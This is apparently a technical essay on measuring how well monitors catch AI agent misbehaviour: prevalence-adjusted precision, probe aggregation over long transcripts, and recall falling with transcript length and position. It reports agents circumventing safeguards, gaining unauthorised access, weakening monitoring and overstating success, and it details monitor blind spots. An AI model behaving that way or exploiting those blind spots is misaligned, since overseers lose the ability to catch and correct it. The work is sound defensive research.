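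Real scores need not be normal, and without that assumption the area constrains recall far less. One monitor might score 1% of clean transcripts above every misbehaving one and rank everything else perfectly. Another might score 98% of misbehaving transcripts above every clean one and scatter the remaining 2% at random among the clean. Both have an area of 0.99, but at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the first has a recall of zero and the second 98%. A developer could use only the leftmost ten-thousandth of the ROC plot's width, which contributes almost nothing to the total area.

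### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) therefore recommend the precision-recall plot in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot When Evaluating Binary Classifiers on Imbalanced Datasets*. They simulated classifiers on balanced data and on data with ten negatives for every positive. The ROC curves looked the same in both settings, while the precision-recall curves were much lower on the imbalanced data. Two of the simulated classifiers had the same area under the ROC curve, although only one was good at putting positives at the very top of the ranking. Their precision-recall curves were clearly different. Saito and Rehmsmeier worry that people looking at an ROC plot will overestimate a classifier when positives are rare.

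McDermott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, contest the idea that imbalance is a reason to prefer the precision-recall curve. Their argument starts by writing both areas in the same form. Take the score of each misbehaving transcript in turn as the threshold, note the false positive rate *f* and the share *q* of all transcripts that the monitor flags there, and average over the misbehaving transcripts:

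ROC area = 1 − average of *f*

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (*f*/*q*).

The precision-recall area differs from the ROC area in dividing by *q*, which is small at a high threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking lower it much more than mistakes further down. In the ROC area, every wrongly ordered pair counts equally. On this account, the choice between the two depends on which mistakes matter to the user, and a low prevalence doesn't settle it. McDermott and colleagues also warn that if positives are more common in one group than another, a developer who optimises the precision-recall area will tend to improve the model for that group first.

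I think most statisticians would agree that they have the stronger theoretical argument, but it makes less difference to monitoring than one might expect.

A developer whose reviewers can open only the highest-scoring transcripts cares most about mistakes at the top of the ranking, and McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend the precision-recall area for such tasks. Their warning about groups also applies to monitors. If agents cut corners in coding sessions far more often than they leak data from office tasks, a better precision-recall area may mean only that the monitor has improved on coding.

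A precision-recall area is only meaningful alongside the prevalence at which it was measured. A monitor with normally distributed scores and an ROC area of 0.99 has a precision-recall area of about 0.99 on a balanced test and about 0.25 at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. A benchmark that reports the balanced figure has the same problem as one that reports the ROC area, because neither figure shows how much precision falls when misbehaviour is rare.

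### How often deployed models misbehave

These metrics need a value for π, and AI developers have begun to publish some. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives rates from the company's internal use of the model, mostly for earlier versions. Attempts to get around restrictions to finish a task appeared in less than 0.01% of completions. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers, such as putting confidential information on a web page that outsiders could open, each appeared in less than 0.0002%.

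A completion is one output of the model, so it corresponds roughly to a step. If every transcript had 400 completions, a rate of 0.01% by completion could mean that anywhere from 0.01% to 4% of transcripts contain an incident, depending on how much the incidents cluster within transcripts. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* also reports one rate by transcript. Clear cover-ups by earlier versions turned up in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The running example, with one bad transcript in 10,000, assumes misbehaviour is at least 100 times as common.

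Later system cards report similar figures. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported attempts to circumvent safeguards, and rarer cases of trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rates below 0.01% for working around safety classifiers and below 0.001% for launching further agents with permission checks disabled. These figures are upper bounds, and their denominators may differ. The monitored traffic for the 5.1 models included test transcripts as well as ordinary work, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion of monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

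Outside Anthropic, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found far higher rates in 8,600 real coding sessions, taken from the SWE-chat collection and the researchers' own sessions. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent had seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission, and in 1.8% it had seriously overstated its success. These are percentages of whole sessions, and they cover acts such as merging code without authorisation or reporting tests that the agent never ran. The gap between 1.9% and 0.01% therefore mainly shows how much prevalence depends on what one counts.

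Prevalence also depends on which environments are sampled. One of Anthropic's classifiers flags training episodes in which a model uses or searches for credentials it should not have. It flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes in a fixed set of older training environments, but Anthropic reports a rate of 0.43% over the model's full training mix.

A monitor produced every one of these rates, and monitors make errors. The share of transcripts that a monitor flags is

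*q* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π).

In the running example *q* is 1.01%, about 100 times the true prevalence. If people check every flag and count only the confirmed ones, the rate becomes *r*π, or 0.0095%, which is slightly too low because the monitor missed five cases. With a recall of 20% it would be 0.002%, and readers couldn't tell from the published figure that the monitor had missed 80 cases. Researchers can reduce false alarms without reading everything. For the coding sessions, a second language model argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether it should stand, but this step can't recover cases that the first model missed.

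The standard epidemiological correction for imperfect tests solves the equation for prevalence, giving π = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). It works well for common conditions. Here, the flagged share *q* is 1.0094% and the true false positive rate *f* is 1%, so if the developer estimated *f* as 1.01%, the corrected prevalence would be negative.

Anthropic's assessment of four cybersecurity incidents (2026) shows the same difficulties on real data. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. A search of about 141,000 transcripts, all from runs where the model might have had internet access, led Anthropic to three of the incidents, which comprised six runs, or one in 23,500. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts.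 A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. That is one run in 69 million, or one in 1.3 million among the transcripts that passed the first stage.

Both prevalences are correct for their own collections but include only what the searches found. Anthropic also tested new offline monitors that read the chain of thought. They would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the outside systems as simulated.

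### Restating a benchmark's precision

A developer with a plausible estimate of prevalence can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to convert precision on a test set into precision in deployment. Dividing the odds that a flag is correct by the test set's odds of misbehaviour gives *r*/*f*, and multiplying *r*/*f* by the odds of misbehaviour in deployment gives the odds that a flag is correct there. For example, the monitor with 95% recall and 1% false positives has a precision of 98.96% on a balanced test, or odds of 95 to 1. The odds of misbehaviour in that test are 1 to 1, so *r*/*f* is 95. Multiplying by deployment odds of 1/9,999 gives odds of 0.0095, which is the same 0.9% precision as before.

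The result is sensitive to rounding. If this precision is reported as "99%", the unrounded value could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, which puts the restated value between 0.65% and 2%.

An F1 score can't be converted to a different prevalence without the recall or precision behind it. In the toy test set, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.35 both gave an F1 of 0.67, but their false positive rates were 0% and 25%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, their precisions would be 100% and 0.03%. The 100% rests on eight clean transcripts, far too few to establish a false positive rate of zero. The area under the precision-recall curve can be recomputed for a lower prevalence from the individual scores, by giving each clean transcript more weight, but not from the original area alone.

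The conversion changes the number of clean transcripts but assumes that they are otherwise the same, which is often untrue. Test designers choose negatives for a purpose, and Ivanova and colleagues are unusually explicit about how they chose theirs. For their test of whether a model was about to stop reasoning, they picked negatives that looked as if the model was about to finish, discarded every case where repeated runs disagreed, and preferred the least obvious positives. Those choices are sensible for comparing methods, but the resulting false positive rate applies to that selection and could be higher or lower on ordinary text.

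Deployment traffic may also include kinds of work that the test set lacks. Anthropic does not use its cybersecurity classifiers during security exercises, because they flag so much there. When Anthropic ran several versions of the classifiers on only the model's actions in the incident transcripts, each flagged more than 40% of the turns, many of them before the model had reached the internet.

A small share of security testing transcripts can cause most of a monitor's false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains misbehaviour and that a monitor catches 95% of these. It also flags 40% of clean transcripts from security testing, which make up 1% of all clean transcripts, and 0.1% of the other clean transcripts. Its overall false positive rate is then 0.5%, and four fifths of its false alarms come from security testing. A developer who used a benchmark without security testing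 would measure a false positive rate of 0.1% and expect a precision of 8.7%, but the actual precision would be 1.9%.

The developer can check the false positive rate without labels, because nearly all deployment transcripts are clean. If the monitor flags 1.01% of them and the prevalence is around 0.01%, the false positive rate is almost exactly 1%, even if the benchmark reported a different rate. This method fails when the false positive rate is close to the prevalence. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag only 195 of the million transcripts, or about 0.02%, and about half of those flags would be real. People can read that many flagged passages and count the real ones.

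## From many token scores to one transcript score

A probe scores every token, but a reviewer needs to know which transcripts to open, so an aggregation rule must combine a transcript's 500,000 token scores into one. The linear probe described at the start averages them. This works well on short texts but very badly on a long transcript with one bad step, because the low scores on the other tokens hide the few high ones. Taking the highest score instead causes the opposite error, since a single high score on a harmless token can get the whole transcript flagged.

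### Five aggregation rules

A transcript of *n* tokens has scores *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. Their mean, (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*, gives every token the same weight, so the 200 misbehaving tokens in the running example together get 0.04% of the weight. A monitor that runs while the agent works can keep a running mean, but each new token then enters with less weight than the one before. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes running means of probe readings that become smoother and less responsive as a chain of thought gets longer. Single-token readings had the opposite fault, jumping by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

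The maximum uses only the highest of the *n* scores, so extra text can't dilute a short signal, but one spuriously high score anywhere can trigger a flag.

The other three rules are compromises. An exponential moving average updates a running score *e* at each token,

*e*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*e*ⱼ₋₁,

and the highest value that *e* reaches becomes the transcript's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, adopted this rule because the dangerous part of a long prompt may be only a tiny fraction of it. They set α to 0.5, so the latest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the last ten together 99.9%. They tested the rule on prompts asking about biological weapons. With the mean, their probe did worse than the smallest of the separate classifiers they had trained for comparison. With the moving average,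 it beat the two smallest.

A rolling-window rule averages the scores in every stretch of *k* consecutive tokens,

*r*ⱼ = (*s*ⱼ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + *s*ⱼ)/*k*,

and takes the highest of these averages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged over 16-token windows when they trained their probes. Without such smoothing, they explain, a single token with a spuriously high score could flag an entire sequence.

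In an attention-weighted mean, the probe learns which tokens to heed. It computes a second number for each token, *q*·*x*ⱼ, from the token's activations *x*ⱼ and another learned list of weights *q*. The transcript's score is

(*a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ)/(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ).

The exponential lets a few tokens outweigh hundreds of others, but every extra token adds to the denominator, so a long transcript can still dilute them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest values of *q*·*x*ⱼ differ by at most δ, no token's share of the weight can exceed exp(δ)/*n*. Attention heads do this kind of weighting inside language models. The researchers measured δ in the heads of two Gemma models, where it averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code.

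Suppose a probe had a δ of 5.7 and gave the highest value to all 200 misbehaving tokens and the lowest to all others. Those 200 tokens would get 99% of the weight in a transcript of 1,000 tokens, 75% in one of 20,000 and 11% in one of 500,000. Some heads in the larger Gemma model had a δ above 30, which would prevent any noticeable dilution at these lengths. Dilution therefore depends on how sharply the probe has learned to distinguish misbehaving tokens from others. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a different weighting function that can ignore irrelevant tokens completely, however many there are.

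### A faint signal in half a million tokens

An idealised case shows how much these differences matter. Clean tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the misbehaving passage raises the score of each of its 200 tokens by one standard deviation. The ROC area over single tokens is 0.76, so the probe separates misbehaving tokens from clean ones better than chance but is far from reliable.

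The passage raises the transcript's mean score by 200/500,000, or 0.0004. The standard error of a mean of 500,000 such scores is 1/√500,000, or 0.0014, so the shift is only about 0.3 standard errors. The ROC area for whole transcripts falls to 0.58.

Using the maximum token score as the transcript score does no better. The highest score among the 200 raised tokens in the misbehaving passage averages about 3.75, but the highest among the 499,800 other tokens averages about 4.7 because there are so many of them. The top-scoring token in the transcript comes from the misbehaving passage only about 3% of the time.

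A 200-token window that exactly covers the passage has an average of 1 and a standard error of 1/√200, or 0.07, so its average is 14 standard errors above zero. Other window lengths give values between these extremes. The table shows, for non-overlapping windows, the expected score in standard errors of the highest-scoring window that contains misbehaviour and of the highest-scoring clean window.

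| Window length (tokens) | Windows in the transcript | Highest window with misbehaviour | Highest clean window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 500,000 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 2,500 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 500,000 (the mean) | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The mean and the maximum both take the highest average over any window of a fixed length. The mean uses a window as long as the transcript, and the maximum uses a window of one token. Both fail here because their windows are far from the length of the passage containing the misbehaviour. A window ten times too long or twenty times too short still works, but by a much smaller margin. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 is as noisy as an average of three tokens, so it is close to the maximum. It would need an α of about 0.01 to smooth as much as a 200-token window.

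The highest score also rises with length in clean text, averaging 3.2 for 1,000 tokens, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.7 for 500,000. Each extra token is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold for the maximum that flags 1% of clean 1,000-token texts flags more than 99% of clean 500,000-token transcripts. If the developer raised the threshold to flag only 1% of these longer transcripts, the chance that at least one token in the misbehaving passage crosses it would fall from about 10% to 0.07%.

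### Correlated noise and unknown lengths

Fourteen standard errors is too optimistic for a real probe, because the scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tracked the effect of a typing error on a model's activations. The effect was large at the misspelt word, carried over to the words after it, and fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

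Suppose the noise had the same value throughout each block of ten tokens. A 200-token window would then average only 20 independent values, and the passage would average 4.5 standard errors above the mean instead of 14. The highest clean window would still be at about 3.5, so most passages would score above it, but some would not.

Averaging can't remove a disturbance that runs throughout the window. David and colleagues tested a probe that averages over the whole message. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall fell by only 0.3 percentage points when a few typing errors occurred near the end, but by almost 17 points when every second word contained one.

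A harmless subject can have the same effect. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, point out that experts discussing biology or chemistry legitimately use the same terms as people asking for weapons. A few such words were enough to make existing probes raise false alarms. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens each, and training penalises uneven evidence in benign texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was about 36% higher than with strong existing probes. However, a high score doesn't require evidence from several places, because the windows overlap and a run of 23 suspicious tokens can supply all eight. The average of the top eight also rises gradually with text length, as the maximum does.

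A developer also doesn't know in advance how long a misbehaving passage will be. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades under the name of scan statistics, which search a sequence for a raised stretch of unknown position and length. According to *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025), a scan reliably finds a stretch of *m* tokens, each raised by μ standard deviations, only if

μ²*m* > 2 ln *n*.

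The right-hand side is about 18 for a transcript of 10,000 tokens and 26 for one of 500,000. At a height of one standard deviation, the shortest passage that a well-fitted window can detect therefore grows from 19 tokens to 27. A passage of the same height would need to be 300 tokens long in the shorter transcript and 2,100 in the longer one to move the overall mean by three standard errors.

To find passages of any length, a monitor can scan with windows of many widths. The extra windows add chances for false alarms and so can require a higher threshold, but *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) reports that the loss of power is small if each width has its own threshold. If all widths share one threshold, the short windows largely determine it, because there are many more independent short windows than long ones. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection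 with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, showed that a scan with a single threshold is optimal only for the shortest signals.

Critics have complained that separate thresholds lose too much power on short signals, which are the ones that matter here. In response, *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) proposes three calibrations, one of which checks only a sparse selection of windows and divides the permitted false alarm rate among them. This method doesn't require normal noise, which helps because even slightly heavier tails can invalidate thresholds derived from a normal distribution. A developer with plenty of clean transcripts can instead set thresholds by running the monitor on them at full length and seeing how high the scores go.

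### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on real text longer than the running example. Their probes for cyberattack requests read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of these probes on 3,175 examples, all but 41 of which were short prompts, and kept the best of 100 training runs for each design. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, using a rule that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic more than missed attacks.

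The 812 benign long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and each combined an ordinary coding request with several code repositories. For the attack prompts, the researchers placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

| Aggregation rule | Short benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
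|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with attention weights | 1.9% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with maxima (20 heads) | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Maximum over attention-weighted 10-token windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
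| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

On short prompts, every probe in the table missed between 8% and 14% of attacks and flagged fewer than 2% of benign prompts. On long prompts, the probes missed anywhere from none to nearly all of the attacks and flagged between 0% and 82% of benign prompts. The attention-weighted mean and the first of the two maximum rules are the best pair to compare, because both probes were trained with attention weights. Replacing the weighted average with a maximum at test time cut the share of missed attacks from 88% to zero but raised the false positive rate from 0% to 44%.

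Part of that inflation arises because each probe has several heads, which score the tokens in different ways, and adds up the highest score from each head. Those scores can come from unrelated parts of the prompt, so a long benign prompt can get a high total without containing a single alarming passage. The 82% may not be typical, though. A similar probe with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of the long benign prompts, and results for maximum-based probes varied widely between training runs.

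Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for their further experiments. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the transcript's score. The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, so the probe probably missed seven. It flagged ten of the 812 benign prompts. The researchers could not statistically distinguish it from their other best designs. One of these came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve arrived at taking maxima on its own, though the score it was optimising included some long prompts.

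Training on long prompts also solved the problem (last row of the table). The attention-weighted mean can therefore work on long text, presumably because the probe learns to give irrelevant tokens much smaller weights. But the activations for such long prompts don't all fit in the training chips' memory, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short examples.

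All of these inputs were user prompts, not agent transcripts. A request for help with an attack differs sharply from the code repositories around it, and it could be much longer than 200 tokens. An agent that copies a password file during a debugging session uses the same kind of command as in the steps before and after. The results are good evidence of how length affects each rule, but the 3.0% and 1.2% may not carry over to agents. Even if they did, in the running example the monitor would raise about 12,300 false alarms for 97 true ones.

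### Why short tests mislead

A developer who relied on an earlier comparison on short texts would probably have chosen one of the two rules that failed on long attacks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested six rules for recognising conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The plain mean, the attention-weighted mean and a similar rule that weights tokens by their own scores did best. The maximum and the rolling-window maximum did worse on most of the test sets. The examples averaged only about 300 tokens, according to He and colleagues, who reused the data.

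The two comparisons differ in task as well as length. McKenzie and colleagues attribute their ranking to the task, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. A maximum uses only the highest token score. A request for a cyberattack, in contrast, is just as harmful with a million tokens of innocent code attached. A mean could still be the better rule for a long transcript if the misbehaviour builds up over the whole session, as when an agent quietly does poor work throughout.

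Longer text also doesn't always weaken the signal. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared max and mean pooling for detecting false statements in language models' answers. On Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of ROC area when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the mean's ROC area also rose, from 0.67 to 0.73. A longer answer has room for more false statements, so the signal can grow with the text. Dilution occurs when the text grows but the misbehaving passage doesn't, so a test needs to vary the length of the text while keeping that passage fixed.

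A single summary score can hide the failure even when the test set includes long text. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates from nine datasets into one weighted figure. The attention-weighted mean had a lower combined error (3.5%) than a 20-head probe that took maxima at test time (4.5%), yet it missed 88% of long attacks and the 20-head probe missed none. The 20-head probe flagged 6.5% of long benign prompts, and the weighting penalised those false alarms heavily.

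Developers should therefore report both error rates separately for each range of transcript lengths, using the threshold they intend to deploy. Recall alone would make the maximum look perfect on long text, and the false positive rate alone would do the same for the attention-weighted mean. An ROC curve for each range would also show whether a separate threshold for long transcripts would solve the problem. It would if long clean transcripts score higher than short ones but still lower than long misbehaving ones. If the two groups of long transcripts overlap, as in the idealised case, no threshold will separate them. Kramár and colleagues also report results using a threshold-setting rule that gives missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, which favours higher thresholds. The rolling-window design then flagged 0.4% of long benign prompts instead of 1.2%, but it missed 10% of long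 attacks instead of 3%.

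## When the same act sits in a longer transcript

A prompted language model has no explicit rule for combining evidence from different steps into a verdict. It reads half a million tokens and answers yes or no, and nobody can see how much weight it gave the one bad step. A longer transcript can still lower its recall. Testers measure this effect by showing the monitor the same act in a short transcript and again in a long one.

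### Length and position

Recall can be written as a function *r*(*b*, *a*), the share of transcripts the monitor flags when a misbehaving passage has *b* tokens of clean transcript before it and *a* tokens after it, measured over many passages. The sum *b* + *a* is approximately the length of the transcript, and *b*/(*b* + *a*) is the position of the passage, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In the running example, the act comes about halfway through, so the developer needs *r*(250,000, 250,000). A test set with no transcript above 100,000 tokens only covers cases where *b* + *a* is below 100,000.

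A length curve shows recall as *b* + *a* grows and the passage's relative position stays the same. A position curve shows recall as the passage moves and *b* + *a* stays fixed. Some tests add text only before the passage, so *b* grows while *a* hardly changes.

The design comes from needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in a long document and ask a language model about it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Greg Kamradt ran one of the first on the long-context models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2023. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, extended the test to 18 models, with 8 document lengths and 11 positions. The question and the hidden sentence stayed the same while the irrelevant text grew, so harder questions could not explain the fall in accuracy at longer lengths. A monitor's task is less specific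 because its prompt describes kinds of misconduct rather than the sentence to look for.

### What else changes in a naturally long transcript

An easier approach is to sort an existing test set by length and compare recall in the short and long halves. Recall can be much lower in the long half even if length has no effect. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of blatant acts and 40% of subtle ones, at any length. If 80% of the acts in short transcripts are blatant but 20% of those in long ones are, its recall is 80% on the short transcripts and 50% on the long ones.

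*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on the related task of reading an agent's failed run and naming the earliest step that caused the failure. Existing systems were right in 35% to 50% of short runs and in fewer than 15% of the longest ones. The paper's own system, TrajDebug, which keeps nearby steps in full and summarises distant ones, stayed above 20%.

Other things besides length changed along that curve. An answer counted only if it named the exact step, so a random guess would be right about one time in 9 on the shortest of the seven datasets and one time in 120 on the longest. Longer runs also contained more minor errors that could be mistaken for the decisive one. Annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and only 50 of them were decisive. The directly prompted models also received truncated versions of transcripts that were too long, so they may sometimes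 not have seen the step they had to name.

The kind of work mattered too. TrajDebug was right on 39% of runs from GAIA, a set of research questions, and 53% of runs from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, even though the runs averaged nearly the same length (28.7 and 29.3 steps). The results are good evidence that long failures are harder to diagnose, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

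Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of length and difficulty afterwards. *ProgramDistill* (2026) describes software tasks in which agents have to make several repairs that depend on one another. Tasks with more repairs led to longer contexts and lower scores. But scores also fell with the number of repairs among runs with contexts of similar length, so length alone could not explain the decline. This correction needs a measure of difficulty, such as the number of repairs. The subtlety of a piece of misbehaviour is harder to measure, and using the same passage in transcripts of different lengths avoids the need to do so.

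### Clean coding sessions as padding

Martin and Roger used the fixed-passage design in two forms. In needle insertion, which tests obvious acts, they took a clean Claude Code transcript and added a harmful command to one of the agent's own commands. The harmful command either sent user data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it. To test subtler acts, they took transcripts of an agent disabling a firewall without justification, from a collection called MonitorBench, and added clean coding sessions before them or on both sides.

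The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. On the MonitorBench transcripts, they missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than without it. In long transcripts, every monitor sometimes missed even the obvious commands.

A ratio of miss rates is hard to interpret without the starting miss rate. No monitor can miss more than 100% of cases, so one that misses 30 times as many in longer transcripts must have missed at most 3.3% in short ones. A monitor whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% has a far worse ratio than one whose miss rate rises from 40% to 80%, but it loses less recall (29 percentage points against 40). If a monitor missed 3 of the 100 acts in the running example in short transcripts, the reported range would imply between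 6 and 90 misses in longer ones.

All the monitors did worst when Martin and Roger put the inserted command in the middle of a transcript, and the effect was stronger without extended reasoning. On the MonitorBench transcripts, the detection rate of a monitor without extended reasoning fell to 5% with 500,000 tokens before the act and 100,000 after. The rate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. The 2-to-30-fold figure comes from padding in front only, which leaves the act near the end of what the monitor reads, so it may understate the effect for an act halfway through.

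Chroma, by contrast, tested 11 positions and found that position had no notable effect. Its models had a question to answer and could search the text for a match, whereas a monitor has to notice something it was not specifically asked about. This may explain the different results, but the two studies also used different models and different lengths and kinds of text.

### Reminders, repeated checks and chunks

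Martin and Roger tried several remedies on the same transcripts. The simplest was to insert a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious commands, but not with the MonitorBench acts when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Letting the monitor reason more usually raised recall, though not for GPT-5.4 on the transcripts padded in front.

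Another remedy was to run the monitor repeatedly as the transcript grew, each time on the whole transcript so far. More frequent checks caught more of the acts. Repeated checks keep *a* small in *r*(*b*, *a*) but do not change *b*. In the running example, if the monitor runs every 40 steps, at most about 50,000 tokens follow the bad step at the first check that includes it, instead of 250,000.

Each check during a run rereads the transcript from the start. Ten evenly spaced checks on a 500,000-token transcript read 2.75 million tokens in total, and a check after each of its 400 steps reads about 100 million, although storing the shared beginning means this takes less compute than the totals suggest. Every check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

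Fine-tuning gave the least encouraging results. Training GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with one-line attacks inserted made it much better at finding similar insertions, but its improvement on the padded MonitorBench transcripts was not statistically significant. Training on the artificial task of checking company spending logs against an approval policy helped slightly with inserted commands but made the monitor worse on MonitorBench.

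Cutting the transcript into chunks reduces both *b* and *a*, and the monitor reads each token only once. Participants in a 30-hour research sprint tried this on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the AI evaluation organisation METR. They used 553 transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens, 293 of them benign and 260 containing sandbagging. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages. For the chunked version, the transcript's score was its highest chunk score. The threshold was 50.

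When the agent deliberately solved only part of a problem, chunking caught about 93% of the transcripts that the whole-transcript reading had missed. It caught about 86% of the misses where the agent imitated a weaker model, and 45% where the agent refused to work. The whole-transcript reading caught only one transcript that chunking missed. Neither method caught any of the 70 transcripts in two other categories, one of which was giving up with resources to spare. The chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts, which is encouraging but can't rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

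This experiment has an advantage over padding because both readings are of the same real run, so the act stays fixed and nobody has to insert anything. It still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because chunking also gives the monitor several chances to give a high score. The chunked monitor did better on the shorter transcripts too, which suggests that extra chances or closer attention explain part of the gain. A fairer comparison would let the monitor read the whole transcript as many times as there are chunks and take the highest score.

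Chunking also hides the rest of the transcript from the monitor. If a user says at the start that the agent may pay only for a hotel, and the agent buys dinner 300 steps later, the chunk with the purchase looks innocent. For acts like this, the distance between the instruction and the violation is a third variable, and a test should vary it separately from *b* and *a*.

### When the average describes no monitor

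A length curve averaged over several monitors can hide large differences between them. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested whether monitors could tell that an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. Each monitor received two runs of the same request, with a different second customer in each, and a rule to block the value the assistant stated if it differed between the runs. Xu varied the session length from 2 to 64 turns and always put the value in the middle.

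Averaged over seven monitors, balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the true negative rate, where guessing gives 50%) declined smoothly with session length, but only two of the monitors got worse. Those two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions, lost up to 39 points, and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. If both failing monitors had lost 39 points and the rest had stayed level, the average would have dropped by only 11 points, a mild decline that none of the monitors showed. Short-session scores did not predict which two would fail.

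All seven are older models, and comparing a value across two runs is a much narrower task than searching a coding session for misconduct. Still, a length curve for one monitor is weak evidence about another.

Xu's control condition shows another problem, which is that a monitor can seem robust to length because it performs at chance on transcripts of every length. Monitors that received only one run scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Xu had built the sessions so that a single run contained no information about the leak, so no monitor could have done better. Robustness to length is useful only if the monitor also has good recall on short transcripts.

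### How natural the test is

An inserted act may stand out from its surroundings and be easier to find than a real one. In *Logic Haystacks*, Sileo raises this problem for long-context tests in general, since models may easily detect and discard unrelated padding. When Chroma hid sentences in a collection of essays, models found those on an unrelated topic more easily than those that fitted in. In a collection of research papers there was almost no difference, and Chroma considers two collections too few for a general conclusion.

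Martin and Roger's fine-tuning results suggest that the problem affects monitors. Training on inserted commands helped mainly with detecting other inserted commands, and the researchers suspect that the model had just become more aware of commands that were out of place. Joining whole sessions avoids altering a step, but it leaves a seam where one task stops and an unrelated one begins. One could check whether a monitor is responding to the insertion or the seam by seeing if it also flags placebos: harmless commands inserted in the same way, and clean sessions joined together.

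If inserted acts are easier to find than natural ones, a test that uses them overstates recall at every transcript length. But it could well understate how much recall falls from short transcripts to long ones.

The content of the padding also matters, perhaps more than the amount. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small language models for the code. When the rest of the context was random words, numbers or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at every length of 8,000 tokens or more. When other statements about secret codes filled the same positions, it answered between 11% and 21% correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same object.

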